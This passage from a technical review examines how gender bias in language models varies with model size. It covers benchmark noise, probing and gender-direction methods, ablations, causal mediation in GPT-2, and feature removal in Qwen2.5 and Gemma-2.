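These tests don't measure stereotypes in the usual sense. USE-5 leaves out the words that could trigger them, and a low score on Winogender could come from a general preference for "he" as easily as from links between particular occupations and genders. The rise in Winogender scores may mean that models with 410M or more parameters adjust the pronoun to the sentence more than the two smallest do.

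### How much of the variation is chance

Sampling error cannot explain the swings on USE-5. With 4,404 pairs, the standard error is about 0.6 points, far less than most of the differences between neighbouring sizes. Winogender has only 240 pairs, which puts its standard error closer to 3 points. Belem and colleagues list errors of up to 0.7 points for it, but a set of 4,404 pairs would be needed to get errors that small. On Winogender, the step between 160M and 410M is therefore clear, but most of the differences above 410M could be sampling error.

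Comparing Pythia's standard and deduplicated copies gives a rough check on whether size causes the trends. If it does, the two copies' scores should rise and fall together as size changes. Across the seven sizes, the correlation between the copies is 0.88 on Winogender but −0.07 on USE-5. On USE-5, the two copies differ by 7.4 points on average at a given size, more than the 5.3 points between neighbouring sizes of the deduplicated copy. The changes in USE-5 scores across sizes are therefore poor evidence about the effect of size, however precisely each score is measured.

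The copies differ in their text as well as in chance, so this check cannot separate the two. The runs in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues) can separate them, because at each size, from 14M to 410M, the runs differ only in their random seeds. *PolyPythias* tracks three gender measures. One tests grammatical gender agreement, which is close to factual gender. The others are CrowS-Pairs and a test of how often the model prefers a male word such as "man" for a person.

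The models began to learn gender agreement between updates 100 and 1,000. At about the same time, they suddenly developed a strong preference for male words, and their CrowS-Pairs scores rose, though less sharply. Small models of different sizes seem to go through the same sequence, at least at this early stage.

The bias scores varied a great deal between seeds. *PolyPythias* suggests, but does not show, that this reflects unreliable benchmarks, with too few or badly written items, more than real differences between the models. Whatever the cause, the variation makes it hard to attribute moderate differences between single runs to size.

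Averages can hide this kind of variation. In the same runs, accuracy on two science benchmarks was steady across seeds, but individual answers agreed only moderately (about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the ten 410M runs also went wrong during training and ended with clearly lower scores. In a family with one run per size, such a run may go unnoticed.

A training experiment on synthetic text illustrates the problem with CrowS-Pairs. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 28,000 human-written biographies. They then trained it five more times, each time on biographies that the latest version of the model had completed from human-written openings. The share of pairs in which it favoured the stereotyped sentence fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. Over the same rounds, the average gap in likelihood between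 the two sentences grew from 2.9 to 4.0. The first figure suggests slightly less bias and the second suggests more, for the same model on the same sentences. (The experiment used a single size, so it shows an effect of data only.)

All the percentages that Proskurina and colleagues report are multiples of 1/320, which implies that their test set has 320 gender pairs. With 320 pairs, a score near 60% has a standard error of almost 3 points. If the Pythia experiment used the same set, differences of a few points between model sizes are hard to interpret.

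The evidence for the direction of the pronoun effect is stronger. The CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias scores both fell at all four sizes. If the swap had no effect, the CrowS-Pairs score alone would do so only one time in sixteen. The claim that larger models changed more is weaker, because it depends on comparing the size of the drop between single runs. The flip at 6.9B has the same problem, and *PolyPythias* can't be used to check it because its largest model has 410M parameters. Another group has trained ten Llama-2-7B models with different seeds, but according to *PolyPythias* it had not released them.

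### How much room a common association needs

The hypothesis about the pronoun swap appeals to capacity, and experiments with synthetic text give an idea of how much capacity models have. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the researchers generated these facts at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model must have stored to reproduce them as well as it did. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.)

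The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The 2-bit figure held across a wide range of sizes, depths and widths. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

Allen-Zhu and Li mention gender as an attribute that carries little information compared with, for example, a passport number. With two possible values, it takes at most one bit. A graded association, such as "mostly female, but less so than nurse", takes more. Suppose a model stored one for each of 1,000 occupations on a scale with 256 steps. It would need 8 bits per occupation, or 8,000 bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, that is about 4,000 parameters, or about 0.02% of the almost 19 million that Pythia 70M has outside its embeddings.

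Even the smallest Pythia model therefore has plenty of capacity to store the link between "nurse" and "she". If capacity matters in the pronoun experiment, it must be for something more demanding, such as how an occupation combines with the rest of the sentence. The "more complex relationships" that Biderman and colleagues mention could be of this kind. The estimate is only a rough guide, because a gender association sums up many conflicting sentences, unlike a birth date, which is either right or wrong.

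Two models with the same capacity could store the same association in different components. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the MLP layers from some models, and after training with 1,000 exposures per fact, these models still stored close to 2 bits per parameter.

Model size could matter more for rare occupations than for common ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the model's capacity to store facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20, compared with 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. Most of the text in a web corpus has nothing to do with any given occupation, so a small model might learn a clear association for "nurse" but little or nothing for a rare occupation.

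Van der Wal found a hint of this in an LSTM, an older type of language model. "Nurse" occurred 783 times in the training text and "receptionist" 66 times. The model learned a strong female association for both words, but learned it earlier for "nurse". "Nurse" also occurs more consistently near female words, so frequency may not be the only reason.

Pythia would allow a proper test, because anyone can count how often each occupation occurs in its training text. If capacity limits small models, the 70M and 12B models should have similar associations for the most common occupations and differ more for rarer ones.

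## Reading gender from a model's internal activations

The training experiments measured how strongly models express gender associations. Two models can express an association equally strongly and still encode it in different layers. Researchers detect such differences by reading gender from the activations, using a probe or a gender direction.

### Training a probe

To find out whether layer 10 of a model encodes gender, a researcher labels some sentences as describing a woman or a man and runs them through the model, keeping its weights fixed. For each sentence, the researcher saves the activation $h$ at layer 10, either at one position or averaged over all positions. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from most of the sentences. In logistic regression, the usual choice, the prediction is

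$$p(\text{female}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training adjusts $b$ and the list of weights $w$, one for each number in $h$. The classifier's accuracy on the remaining sentences indicates how much gender information it can read from layer 10. Repeating this for every layer gives a profile of the whole model.

High accuracy isn't strong evidence on its own. With enough examples, a probe can also do well on the activations of an untrained network, because those still depend on the input words. Minimum description length probing therefore takes into account how much data the probe needs. Imagine sending someone the gender labels of 1,000 biographies when the recipient already has the activations. Without a probe, each label costs one bit. With a probe, the sender transmits a first block of labels at full price, and both sides train the same probe on it. From then on, a label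 to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs only $-\log_2 p$ bits, or 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9. After each block, both sides retrain the probe on all the labels so far. For $n$ labels, of which $n_1$ are in the first block,

$$L = n_1 - \sum_i \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1), \qquad \text{compression} = \frac{n}{L}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. A compression of 1 means that the probe saved nothing. The faster it learns gender from a layer, the higher the compression.

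Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, applied this method to several models, using a dataset of 396,347 biographies. (Their formula inverts the ratio, but they also describe higher compression as more gender information.) They found no compression of gender information in the first layers of BERT-base (110M parameters, 12 layers), but high compression from the first layer of BERT-large (340M parameters, 24 layers). In later layers, compression in both models fell until, near the final layers, it was lower than in a copy of the model with random weights. It then rose to its maximum in the last layer.

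This is one of the few direct comparisons of two sizes, and it suggests that size affects where a model encodes gender. But it covers only one pair of models, and RoBERTa runs that differ only in their seed end up with quite different gender associations. Biographies also tend to include the subject's pronouns, "she" or "he". Unless these words are removed, the probe mostly detects factual gender, and the first-layer difference may only mean that pronouns are easier to detect in BERT-large.

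BERT is also an encoder, an older kind of model whose activation at "nurse" can reflect a pronoun later in the sentence. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, that activation depends only on "nurse" and the words before it, so the pattern of gender information across layers may differ from BERT's.

### Computing a gender direction

A gender direction needs fewer examples than a probe. The researcher takes $n$ pairs of words that differ in gender, such as "woman" and "man", and records the activations $f_i$ and $m_i$ of the female and male word in each pair. The average difference, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction $g$. The score of any other activation $h$ is its projection onto $g$:

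$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - m_i), \qquad g = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}, \qquad s = h \cdot g$$

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per position. If "woman" is at (5, 4) and "man" at (1, 1), they differ by (4, 3). If "she" is at (3, 6) and "he" at (1, 1), they differ by (2, 5). The average difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $g$ = (0.6, 0.8). A nurse at (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, and an electrician at (4, 1) scores 3.2.

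The point halfway between the average female word and the average male word scores 3.9, so the nurse is on the female side and the electrician is on the male side, even though both scores are positive. A score of zero has no special meaning unless the researcher first subtracts a neutral reference point. Differences between occupations don't depend on the reference point.

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the difference between paired words a single direction captures. They used nine word pairs, averaged each word's activations over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts, and took the direction along which paired words varied most. This direction accounted for 32–42% of the variation in the four models they studied, so the paired words also differed in many other ways.

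For first names, the gender direction nevertheless captured most of the gender information that a classifier could use. An and colleagues inserted 470 names into the same sentences and trained classifiers to predict whether each name belongs mostly to women or mostly to men. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier given the full activation was right 75.5% of the time. One given only the projection onto the gender direction was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% for a random direction.

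Occupations changed the names' scores. When the prompt described someone as a nurse, the name's activation moved in the female direction, while a male-dominated occupation moved it in the male direction. Names common among both women and men generally moved further than clearly female or male ones. The models' answers about whether the person was male or female shifted in the same way.

The scores predicted biased decisions less reliably. An and colleagues had each model guess occupations from biographies in about 3.5 million prompts, changing only the name. Llama identified pastors correctly more often when they had masculine names, and dietitians when they had feminine ones. The link between a name's gender score and the probability of an occupation partly matched these biases, with a correlation across occupations of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. But this internal measure did not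 show the bias for "nurse" and "journalist", and it falsely indicated one for "physician" and "accountant".

The smallest of the four models, Phi-3.5-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters, and the others have 7 or 8 billion. Each comes from a different developer, so differences between them are weak evidence about the effect of size. An and colleagues list model size among their open questions.

### Encoded and expressed bias on the same prompts

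Earlier studies mostly found weak correlations between bias in activations and bias in outputs. Bouchouchi and colleagues suspected this was because those studies used different prompts for the two measurements, so they used the same prompts for both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. The prompts covered 14 professions and 16 sports. Control prompts, such as "A person has asthma", mentioned diseases, months, languages or colours, which should have little to do with gender.

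The activation came from the last word position, where it can draw on the whole prompt. From the scores $s(e)$ of individual professions or other items $e$ along the gender direction, the researchers calculated a latent score for each category:

$$S = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } s(e)}{\text{average length of } h}$$

The division is necessary because activation vectors tend to be longer in later layers. For comparison, the researchers also calculated $S$ for 200 random directions per layer and category. Professions and sports scored well above the range for random directions, while the control categories scored about the same as them.

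For professions, the latent scores also matched the outputs. In Llama, the professions with more female activations were generally those for which the model more often wrote about a woman. This rank correlation was high from the earliest layers for professions but close to zero for diseases. The gender direction comes from words like "woman" and "man", so professions seem to share part of their encoding with factual gender. This fits Veloso and Schütze's finding that factual gender and gender associations rely on much the same components.

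Fine-tuning on over 12,000 examples made the models express less bias, but their latent scores for professions and sports stayed above the random range. After fine-tuning, Llama's latent scores correlated with its original outputs about as strongly as they had before.

To test whether the model uses the encoded gender, they replaced the activation at every layer and position with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot g)\,g$$

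In the two-number example, this moves the nurse to (1.12, −0.84) and the electrician to (2.08, −1.56). Both score zero on the gender direction but still differ from each other. The same ablation removed most of the spread in the original Llama model's expressed scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. It also worked on the fine-tuned model when a prompt had brought the stereotypes back.

Removing the gender direction from the original model also reduced bias outside short prompts, in both reading texts for English learners and bedtime stories. Fine-tuning reduced bias in the reading texts from 0.28 to 0.08 but didn't reduce it in the bedtime stories.

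The evidence that Llama uses the gender direction is good but incomplete, because Bouchouchi and colleagues compared the ablated model only with the intact one, not with a model that had a different direction ablated. Their expressed score also falls if the model writes more gender-neutral text, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that women and men became equally likely.

The study tests only one model size per family, so it can't show whether size matters. Even if it tested more sizes, a modest difference between an 8B and a 70B model would be hard to tell from chance, because its rank correlation uses only 14 professions and so has a standard error of about 0.28 if there is no true relationship.

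### When probes mislead

A probe can fail to find gender that is present. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied what happens when only some of the sentences mention gender. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen sentence labelled female above one labelled male. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. If a share $\alpha$ of the sentences contain a gender marker such as "woman" and the rest have random labels, the best possible AUC under their assumptions is

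$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

Here $s$ is the distance between the female and male averages relative to the spread within each group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences have a marker, only one does, or neither does. When neither does, the probe does no better than chance.

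Two models can get the same AUC even if one separates women and men far more clearly than the other, because the test can be too easy or too hard. If every sentence has a marker, the AUC is already above 0.997 at a separation of 4. The six models that Hai and Li tested had separations from 8.3 to 18.7, and all of them scored 1.000 for gender. If only 30% of sentences have a marker, even perfect separation gives an AUC of at most 0.755, and the models scored between 0.67 and 0.72. With 300 sentences, the probe detects nothing unless at least 5–6% of them have a marker.

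A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations could tell with 71.7% accuracy whether the name at the end of a message was a woman's or a man's, but changing the name had no effect on the model's answers.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a similar gap in Mistral-7B for combinations of age, education, income, race, religion and politics, but did not include gender. Robbani measured how much groups differ in their answers to American opinion surveys and compared this with the distances between their activations. In the best places within the model, the two sets of distances had a correlation of up to about 0.6. Yet when the prompt described a member of a completely different group, the predicted answers moved towards that group's real answers by less than 2% of the model's total error.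 The groups whose activation distances best matched the survey differences were not the ones for which the model used the information most clearly.

A probe may also work best at a different layer from the one where the information has most influence on the output. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes to distinguish stereotyped from correct answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes did best in or just after the middle of the network, at layer 15 of 32 in Llama. Estimated influence on the output peaked at the last layer in all three models, which is 36% to 53% of the network's depth beyond the best layer for probing. Some of this gap may come from how influence was estimated, using a linear approximation that should be more accurate close to the output. The researchers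 deliberately chose models of similar size, so the gap could be wider or narrower in a 70B model.

### Comparing sizes fairly

Four of the models that Hai and Li tested are the members of the GPT-2 family, and they measured all of them at the middle layer. The separation between sentences about women and men rose steadily with size:

| GPT-2 size | AUC, all sentences marked | Separation for gender | Separation for age |
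|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 1.000 | 10.4 | 18.8 |
| 355M | 1.000 | 14.2 | 27.8 |
| 774M | 1.000 | 16.4 | 33.3 |
| 1.5B | 1.000 | 18.7 | 39.8 |

Measured separations tend to be too large when activations have many dimensions and there are few sentences, and this error would be larger for wider models. Hai and Li corrected for it by estimating the difference between the groups separately on two halves of the data, so the rise is probably real. But separations for race, religion and age rose even faster, so larger GPT-2 models may simply distinguish all kinds of words more clearly. The sentences contained explicit words such as "man" and "woman", so the figures concern factual gender. Hai and Li didn't test whether the models use this information.

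The measured effect of model size can depend on how researchers compute the gender direction. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, asked Alibaba's first-generation Qwen chat models to name the gender indicated in a sentence and compared their answers with projections onto a gender direction. When they computed the direction as a simple difference of averages, the correlation was 0.88 for the 1.8B model and 0.69 for the 7B. When they weighted each sentence by how strongly the model leaned towards one gender, it was 0.88 for both. Removing the weighted direction also had a similar effect at both sizes, reducing the average lean from 0.53 to 0.14 in the 1.8B model and from 0.51 to 0.12 in the 7B. Many of the sentences stated the gender outright, so this measure also mixes factual with stereotypical gender.

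A fair comparison should match layers by relative depth. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found that depth was the most stable influence on the geometry of activations in Qwen2.5 and other models, with a marked change between the middle layers and the last. Matching layers may not be enough, because Hai and Li found that the best layer for a probe varied between models and was often an early one. Comparing probe results across all layers is safer.

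Researchers also need to correct for width when comparing models. If activations vary equally in all directions, their spread along any one direction is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width. Llama 3 70B is twice as wide as the 8B, so a random direction's latent score would be about 30% lower in the 70B for that reason alone. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so researchers should measure the range for random directions separately in each model, as Bouchouchi and colleagues did for each layer.

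Tests of whether a model uses the information also need a baseline. In *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive rather than gender bias, changing activations along a direction for the intended kind of bias lowered the bias score by 0.14 on average, while using a direction for a different kind of bias lowered it by 0.13. *CogBias* concludes that any large enough disturbance reduces the scores. Removing a random direction is a weak check against this because it usually takes away only a tiny part of the activation. A better baseline would disturb the activation as much as removing the gender direction does.

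The model must also still be able to do the task. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tried to change decisions by shifting activations along a direction for race. This worked in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below one half, so the model was no longer answering properly. The study suggests scale may be the reason, but the two models also come from different families.

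The closest test across several sizes of Qwen2.5 covers stereotyped answers in general rather than gender specifically. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) removed a direction that separates stereotyped answers from other answers in the 1.5B, 3B and 7B instruction-tuned models. They tested the models on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about two people with "unknown" as an answer option. On questions that didn't give enough information to answer, the bias score fell in 10 of 11 categories for the two smaller models and in all 11 for the 7B. On age questions in the 7B model, removing a random direction instead had almost no effect.

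Part of the improvement came from the model answering less often. In the gender category, the 7B model's bias score fell from 0.078 to 0.006, while the share of questions where it picked a person fell from 61% to 36%. The lower answer rate alone would have reduced the score to about 0.046, which accounts for a little under half of the drop. If abstention changes by different amounts at different model sizes, the resulting difference in bias scores can look like a difference in how much the models rely on the direction.

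No published study appears to have compared gender encoding across several sizes of Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 with all of these controls. Bouchouchi and colleagues' method would need only moderate changes: more professions, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and disturbances of equal size as a baseline for the ablation. If removing the gender direction eliminated the association in the 8B model but left much of it in the 70B, the larger model might spread gender over several directions. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) found this in a Dutch BERT model, where male information occupied many dimensions and female information fewer. Researchers would therefore have to remove several directions from the 70B model before concluding that it stores or retrieves the association differently.

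## Intervening on attention heads and neurons

When Bouchouchi and colleagues removed the gender direction, they changed the activations at every layer and position at once. The result showed that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses gender information, but not which components supply it or pass it on. To find those components, researchers change a few attention heads or neurons at a time and measure the effect on the model's predictions of "she" and "he". Most of these studies test only one model size per family, and the main exceptions are studies of GPT-2 and Gemma-2.

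### Causal mediation in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the different ways a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches that lead them to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In a language model, changing a word in the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, and an attention head or neuron corresponds to the aspirin.

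They measure bias as the probability of the less stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the more stereotypical one. For "The nurse said that",

$$y_{\text{nurse}} = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} = \frac{3.1}{22.4} \approx 0.14$$

With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rises to 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. The total effect is the relative change:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 \approx \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

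(Without rounding the two ratios first, it is 93.8.)

To get the indirect effect of a component $z$, the researcher runs the "nurse" prompt but gives $z$ the activation it would have had with "man". For the direct effect, the researcher runs the "man" prompt and keeps $z$ at its "nurse" value:

$$\text{indirect} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z=\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\,z=\text{nurse}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

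If changing one head in this way doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, that head would have an indirect effect of 1.

The total effect includes the factual gender conveyed by the word "man", so a large total effect doesn't necessarily mean a strong stereotype. On a logarithmic scale the contributions of the two words add up, and in this example "man" accounts for 2.57 of 4.55, more than half. A larger model could have a larger total effect simply because it assigns a higher probability to "he" after "man".

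Vig and colleagues measured total effects at five sizes of GPT-2, using two main sets of sentences. The Professions set combines 169 professions with 17 templates to form prompts like "The nurse said that". The other set comes from Winobias and includes prompts like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model can continue this prompt with "was caring", which suits a stereotypical nurse, or "was screaming", which suits the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and measured how far the model shifted toward "was screaming".

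| GPT-2 size | Winobias, selected sentences | Winobias, all sentences | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82M (distilled) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 130.9 |
| 117M | 0.25 | 0.12 | 112.3 |
| 345M | 0.77 | 0.47 | 116.0 |
| 774M | 0.75 | 0.43 | 96.9 |
| 1.5B | 1.05 | 0.66 | 225.2 |

(The 117M and 345M models are the ones that Hai and Li list as 124M and 355M.)

The selected sentences exclude those where the pronoun had the opposite of the expected effect and the quarter of the rest with the weakest effects. The researchers made this selection separately for each model, so even a model without stereotypes would get a positive score. An untrained copy of the 117M model scored 0.07 on its selected sentences, not far below the distilled model's 0.12. The scores for all sentences avoid this problem and also rise with size, most steeply between 117M and 345M.

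Larger GPT-2 models may have stronger stereotypes, or they may just be better at identifying whom a pronoun refers to. A model that can't use "she" to choose between the nurse and the farmer will show no effect on Winobias, however strongly it associates nurses with women. The Professions sentences don't require this skill, and the effect on them shows no clear trend from 82M to 774M. This suggests that much of the rise on Winobias comes from better pronoun resolution rather than stronger stereotypes.

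The jump on Professions at 1.5B is harder to interpret because there is only one model per size and because an average of ratios depends heavily on the few sentences with the largest values. When Vig and colleagues tested the templates with "man" as the subject, the ratio of "he" to "she" ranged from 3.0 to 55.4 across templates.

### Where the effect sits in GPT-2

Model size changes the strength of the effect much more than its location. To locate the effect among the heads, Vig and colleagues replaced one head's attention weights on a Winobias sentence with its weights after the pronoun swap. In the 117M model, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six of those 10 were in layers 4 and 5. At every size, the most influential heads were in the middle layers. The table gives the layers of the heads that Vig and colleagues chose as examples.

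| GPT-2 size | Number of layers | Layers of the example heads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82M (distilled) | 6 | 2–3 | 0.33–0.50 |
| 117M | 12 | 4–5 | 0.33–0.42 |
| 345M | 24 | 6–10 | 0.25–0.42 |
| 774M | 36 | 15–16 | 0.42–0.44 |
| 1.5B | 48 | 16–17 | 0.33–0.35 |

Some heads also seem to have the same function in models of different sizes. In the 117M model, one head attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical person, another to the words just after that person, and a third to the other person. The larger models have heads with similar attention patterns, though the published examples for them use a single sentence. This is roughly what we would expect if the models share a mechanism. However, the heads are in almost the same layers in the 774M and 1.5B models, even though the 1.5B model has twelve more layers, so relative depth is only an approximate guide to where a corresponding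 head will be.

The distilled model was the only one of the five in which the direct effect was larger than the indirect effect through all heads together, so the occupations in the sentence had less influence through attention in that model.

Vig and colleagues also intervened on what they call neurons. These are the individual numbers in the model's running sum at the position of the profession, not the MLP neurons that other studies examine. In all five models, the most influential neurons were in the embedding and the first layer. In the 117M model, 4% of the neurons were enough to produce the whole effect, and more than half of those were in the embedding or the first layer.

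Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so it must produce the total effect. By the middle layers, attention heads have already copied information from "nurse" to later positions, and a change at "nurse" comes too late to affect what they copied. This method therefore tends to find strong effects in early layers whatever the model stores there, so those effects don't show that GPT-2 stores the gender of "nurse" in its embeddings. But the effect fell more gradually in most of the models from other families that Vig and colleagues tested, and in one of them, Transformer-XL, it grew over the first third of the layers.

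Measuring effects as a ratio also affects how much the components seem to reinforce one another. In the 117M model, the effects of changing each number separately add up to 4.0, while changing all of them together has an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues interpret the gap as synergy. But a hundred independent changes that each raise a ratio by 5% together multiply it by about 131, even though their separate effects add up to only 5. At least part of the apparent synergy could come from this compounding.

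### Clusters of heads in Qwen2.5

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, looked for similar heads in the 7B and 32B instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and in QwQ, a reasoning model with the same architecture as the 32B. Their main question was whether asking a model to reason step by step reduces gender bias.

Researchers used gender questions from the StereoSet benchmark with three possible answers: a stereotypical one, an anti-stereotypical one, and an option such as "Cannot be determined". They calculated a score for each head from the log ratio of its attention to the stereotypical words over the anti-stereotypical ones. A positive score means the head attends more to the stereotypical words. In each model, the heads whose scores varied most with the answer formed a few clusters.

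| Model | Number of layers | Earlier cluster | Relative depth | Later clusters | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Around layer 8 | 0.29 | Layers 14–17 | 0.50–0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ | 64 | Around layer 20 | 0.31 | Layers 35–38 | 0.55–0.59 |

Pearman and colleagues report only the layer numbers. Dividing them by the number of layers gives the relative depths, which match closely across models. With only three clusters per model, the match could be partly luck. QwQ adds little independent evidence because it has the same design as the 32B model. Groups of neighbouring heads in Qwen2.5 also share some weights, so a run of adjacent heads may count as one or two units.

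A more serious concern is that these clusters may have nothing to do with gender. Their heads attended more to the stereotypical words when the model chose the stereotypical answer, and more to the anti-stereotypical words when it chose the anti-stereotypical one. Heads that locate the chosen option in any multiple-choice question would do the same. The clusters may therefore be in corresponding places because both models answer multiple-choice questions similarly. Running the same analysis on questions about another subject, such as geography, would help show whether the clusters are specific to gender.

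Pearman and colleagues describe the clusters as central to the choice of answer, but they base this on a correlation between attention and answers, not on switching the clusters off.

Pearman and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's answer. Apart from some in the earliest layers, the probes did well whether a layer had much stereotype-related attention or little. Information about the upcoming answer thus seems to be available through most of the network, although the heads that attend to the relevant words are concentrated in a few layers.

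### Removing features from Gemma-2

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) intervened on two sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B models. They switched off features from a sparse autoencoder rather than heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

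The researchers gave each model lists of eight first names or eight professions and asked it to label every item "Male" or "Female". The name task tests whether the model recognises gender, and the profession task tests whether it stereotypes. For each task, they found the 100 features in each layer that most influenced the label, set them to zero, and ran both tasks again. They did the same for race, with four labels.

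The skew in the table is 0 if a model gives a profession each label equally often and 1 if it always gives the profession the same label. Each change has two figures, one for features found with names and one for features found with professions.

| | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Names given the right gender | 80.8% | 87.3% |
| Gender skew of professions | 0.115 | 0.686 |
| Change after removing gender features | −24.0%, −23.6% | −6.1%, −3.5% |
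| Names given the right race | 61.8% | 94.9% |
| Race skew of professions | 0.275 | 0.455 |
| Change after removing race features | −2.5% to −3.9% | −34.2%, −23.1% |

Removing the gender features didn't make either model worse at recognising the gender of names. Shan and Mueller conclude that gender stereotypes are fairly separate from gender recognition at both sizes. For race, they suggest that the 2B model spreads the information over more features, so removing 100 per layer has little effect. They also warn that the 2B model is much worse at recognising race to begin with, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

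The gender results differ less between sizes than the percentages suggest. The 2B model has so little skew that a 24% reduction is only about 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the 6.1% reduction in the 9B model. For race, the reduction is much larger in the 9B model in both absolute and percentage terms. The two models differ much more in their gender skew before any intervention, which is 0.115 in the 2B model and 0.686 in the 9B model. A model would have a skew of 0.115 if it labelled every profession about 70% one gender and 30% the other, and a skew of 0.686 if the split were about 94% to 6%. The larger model therefore expresses a much stronger gender association in this task, and the ablation leaves most of it in place.

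In a separate test of the 9B model, Shan and Mueller used Winogender sentences in which the pronoun contradicts the occupation's gender stereotype. Removing the most influential gender features raised the model's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. Removing features chosen in three other ways, including by simple correlation with the gender labels, raised it to between 78.3% and 78.9%, so the improvement doesn't depend much on identifying the right features.

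Shan and Mueller only observed the behaviour of the Llama models, because the available sparse autoencoders for Llama gave scores too low for a reliable ablation. They ran the labelling tasks on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the result depended on the answer format. The gender skew was almost the same when the models wrote the label after the profession (0.761 for the 8B and 0.768 for the 70B), but not when they wrote it before the profession (0.131 for the 8B and 0.483 for the 70B). In the second format, the 8B model also gave only about 64% of names the right gender, so its low skew may come from confusion about the task. The two models also belong to different releases, so comparing them is a poor test of size.

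### Do stereotypes and facts share components?

Veloso and Schütze came to nearly the opposite conclusion about Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, one size from each of two families. Stereotypical and factual circuits overlapped in both models. To find the circuits, they scored each connection between components by how much it contributed to the difference between a prompt and its gender-swapped version, then looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. A circuit with 10,000 connections uses less than 1% of the total.

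Some of this overlap may have little to do with gender. In Llama, a circuit for naming a person's gender recovered on average 77.2% of the model's behaviour on prompts that ask for the gender and 72.9% on prompts that ask for a pronoun. Circuits that work almost as well on a different kind of question may contain components that the model needs for almost any short prompt.

The neuron ablations are more specific, since switching off random neurons had no significant effect. But the selected neurons affected more than the choice between two genders. After Veloso and Schütze switched off 50 neurons in Llama, the probability share of neutral words such as "they" rose from 3.4% to 29.2% on stereotypical prompts, while the share of the unexpected gender fell slightly. In OLMo, they switched off only five neurons and looked at the ten most likely next words on prompts that call for a pronoun. Personal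 pronouns among these words dropped from 308 to 130 and verbs rose from 232 to 344, so the model had become less likely to produce a pronoun at all. Some neurons mattered only for stereotypes, but switching them off had too weak an effect to change which answer the model preferred.

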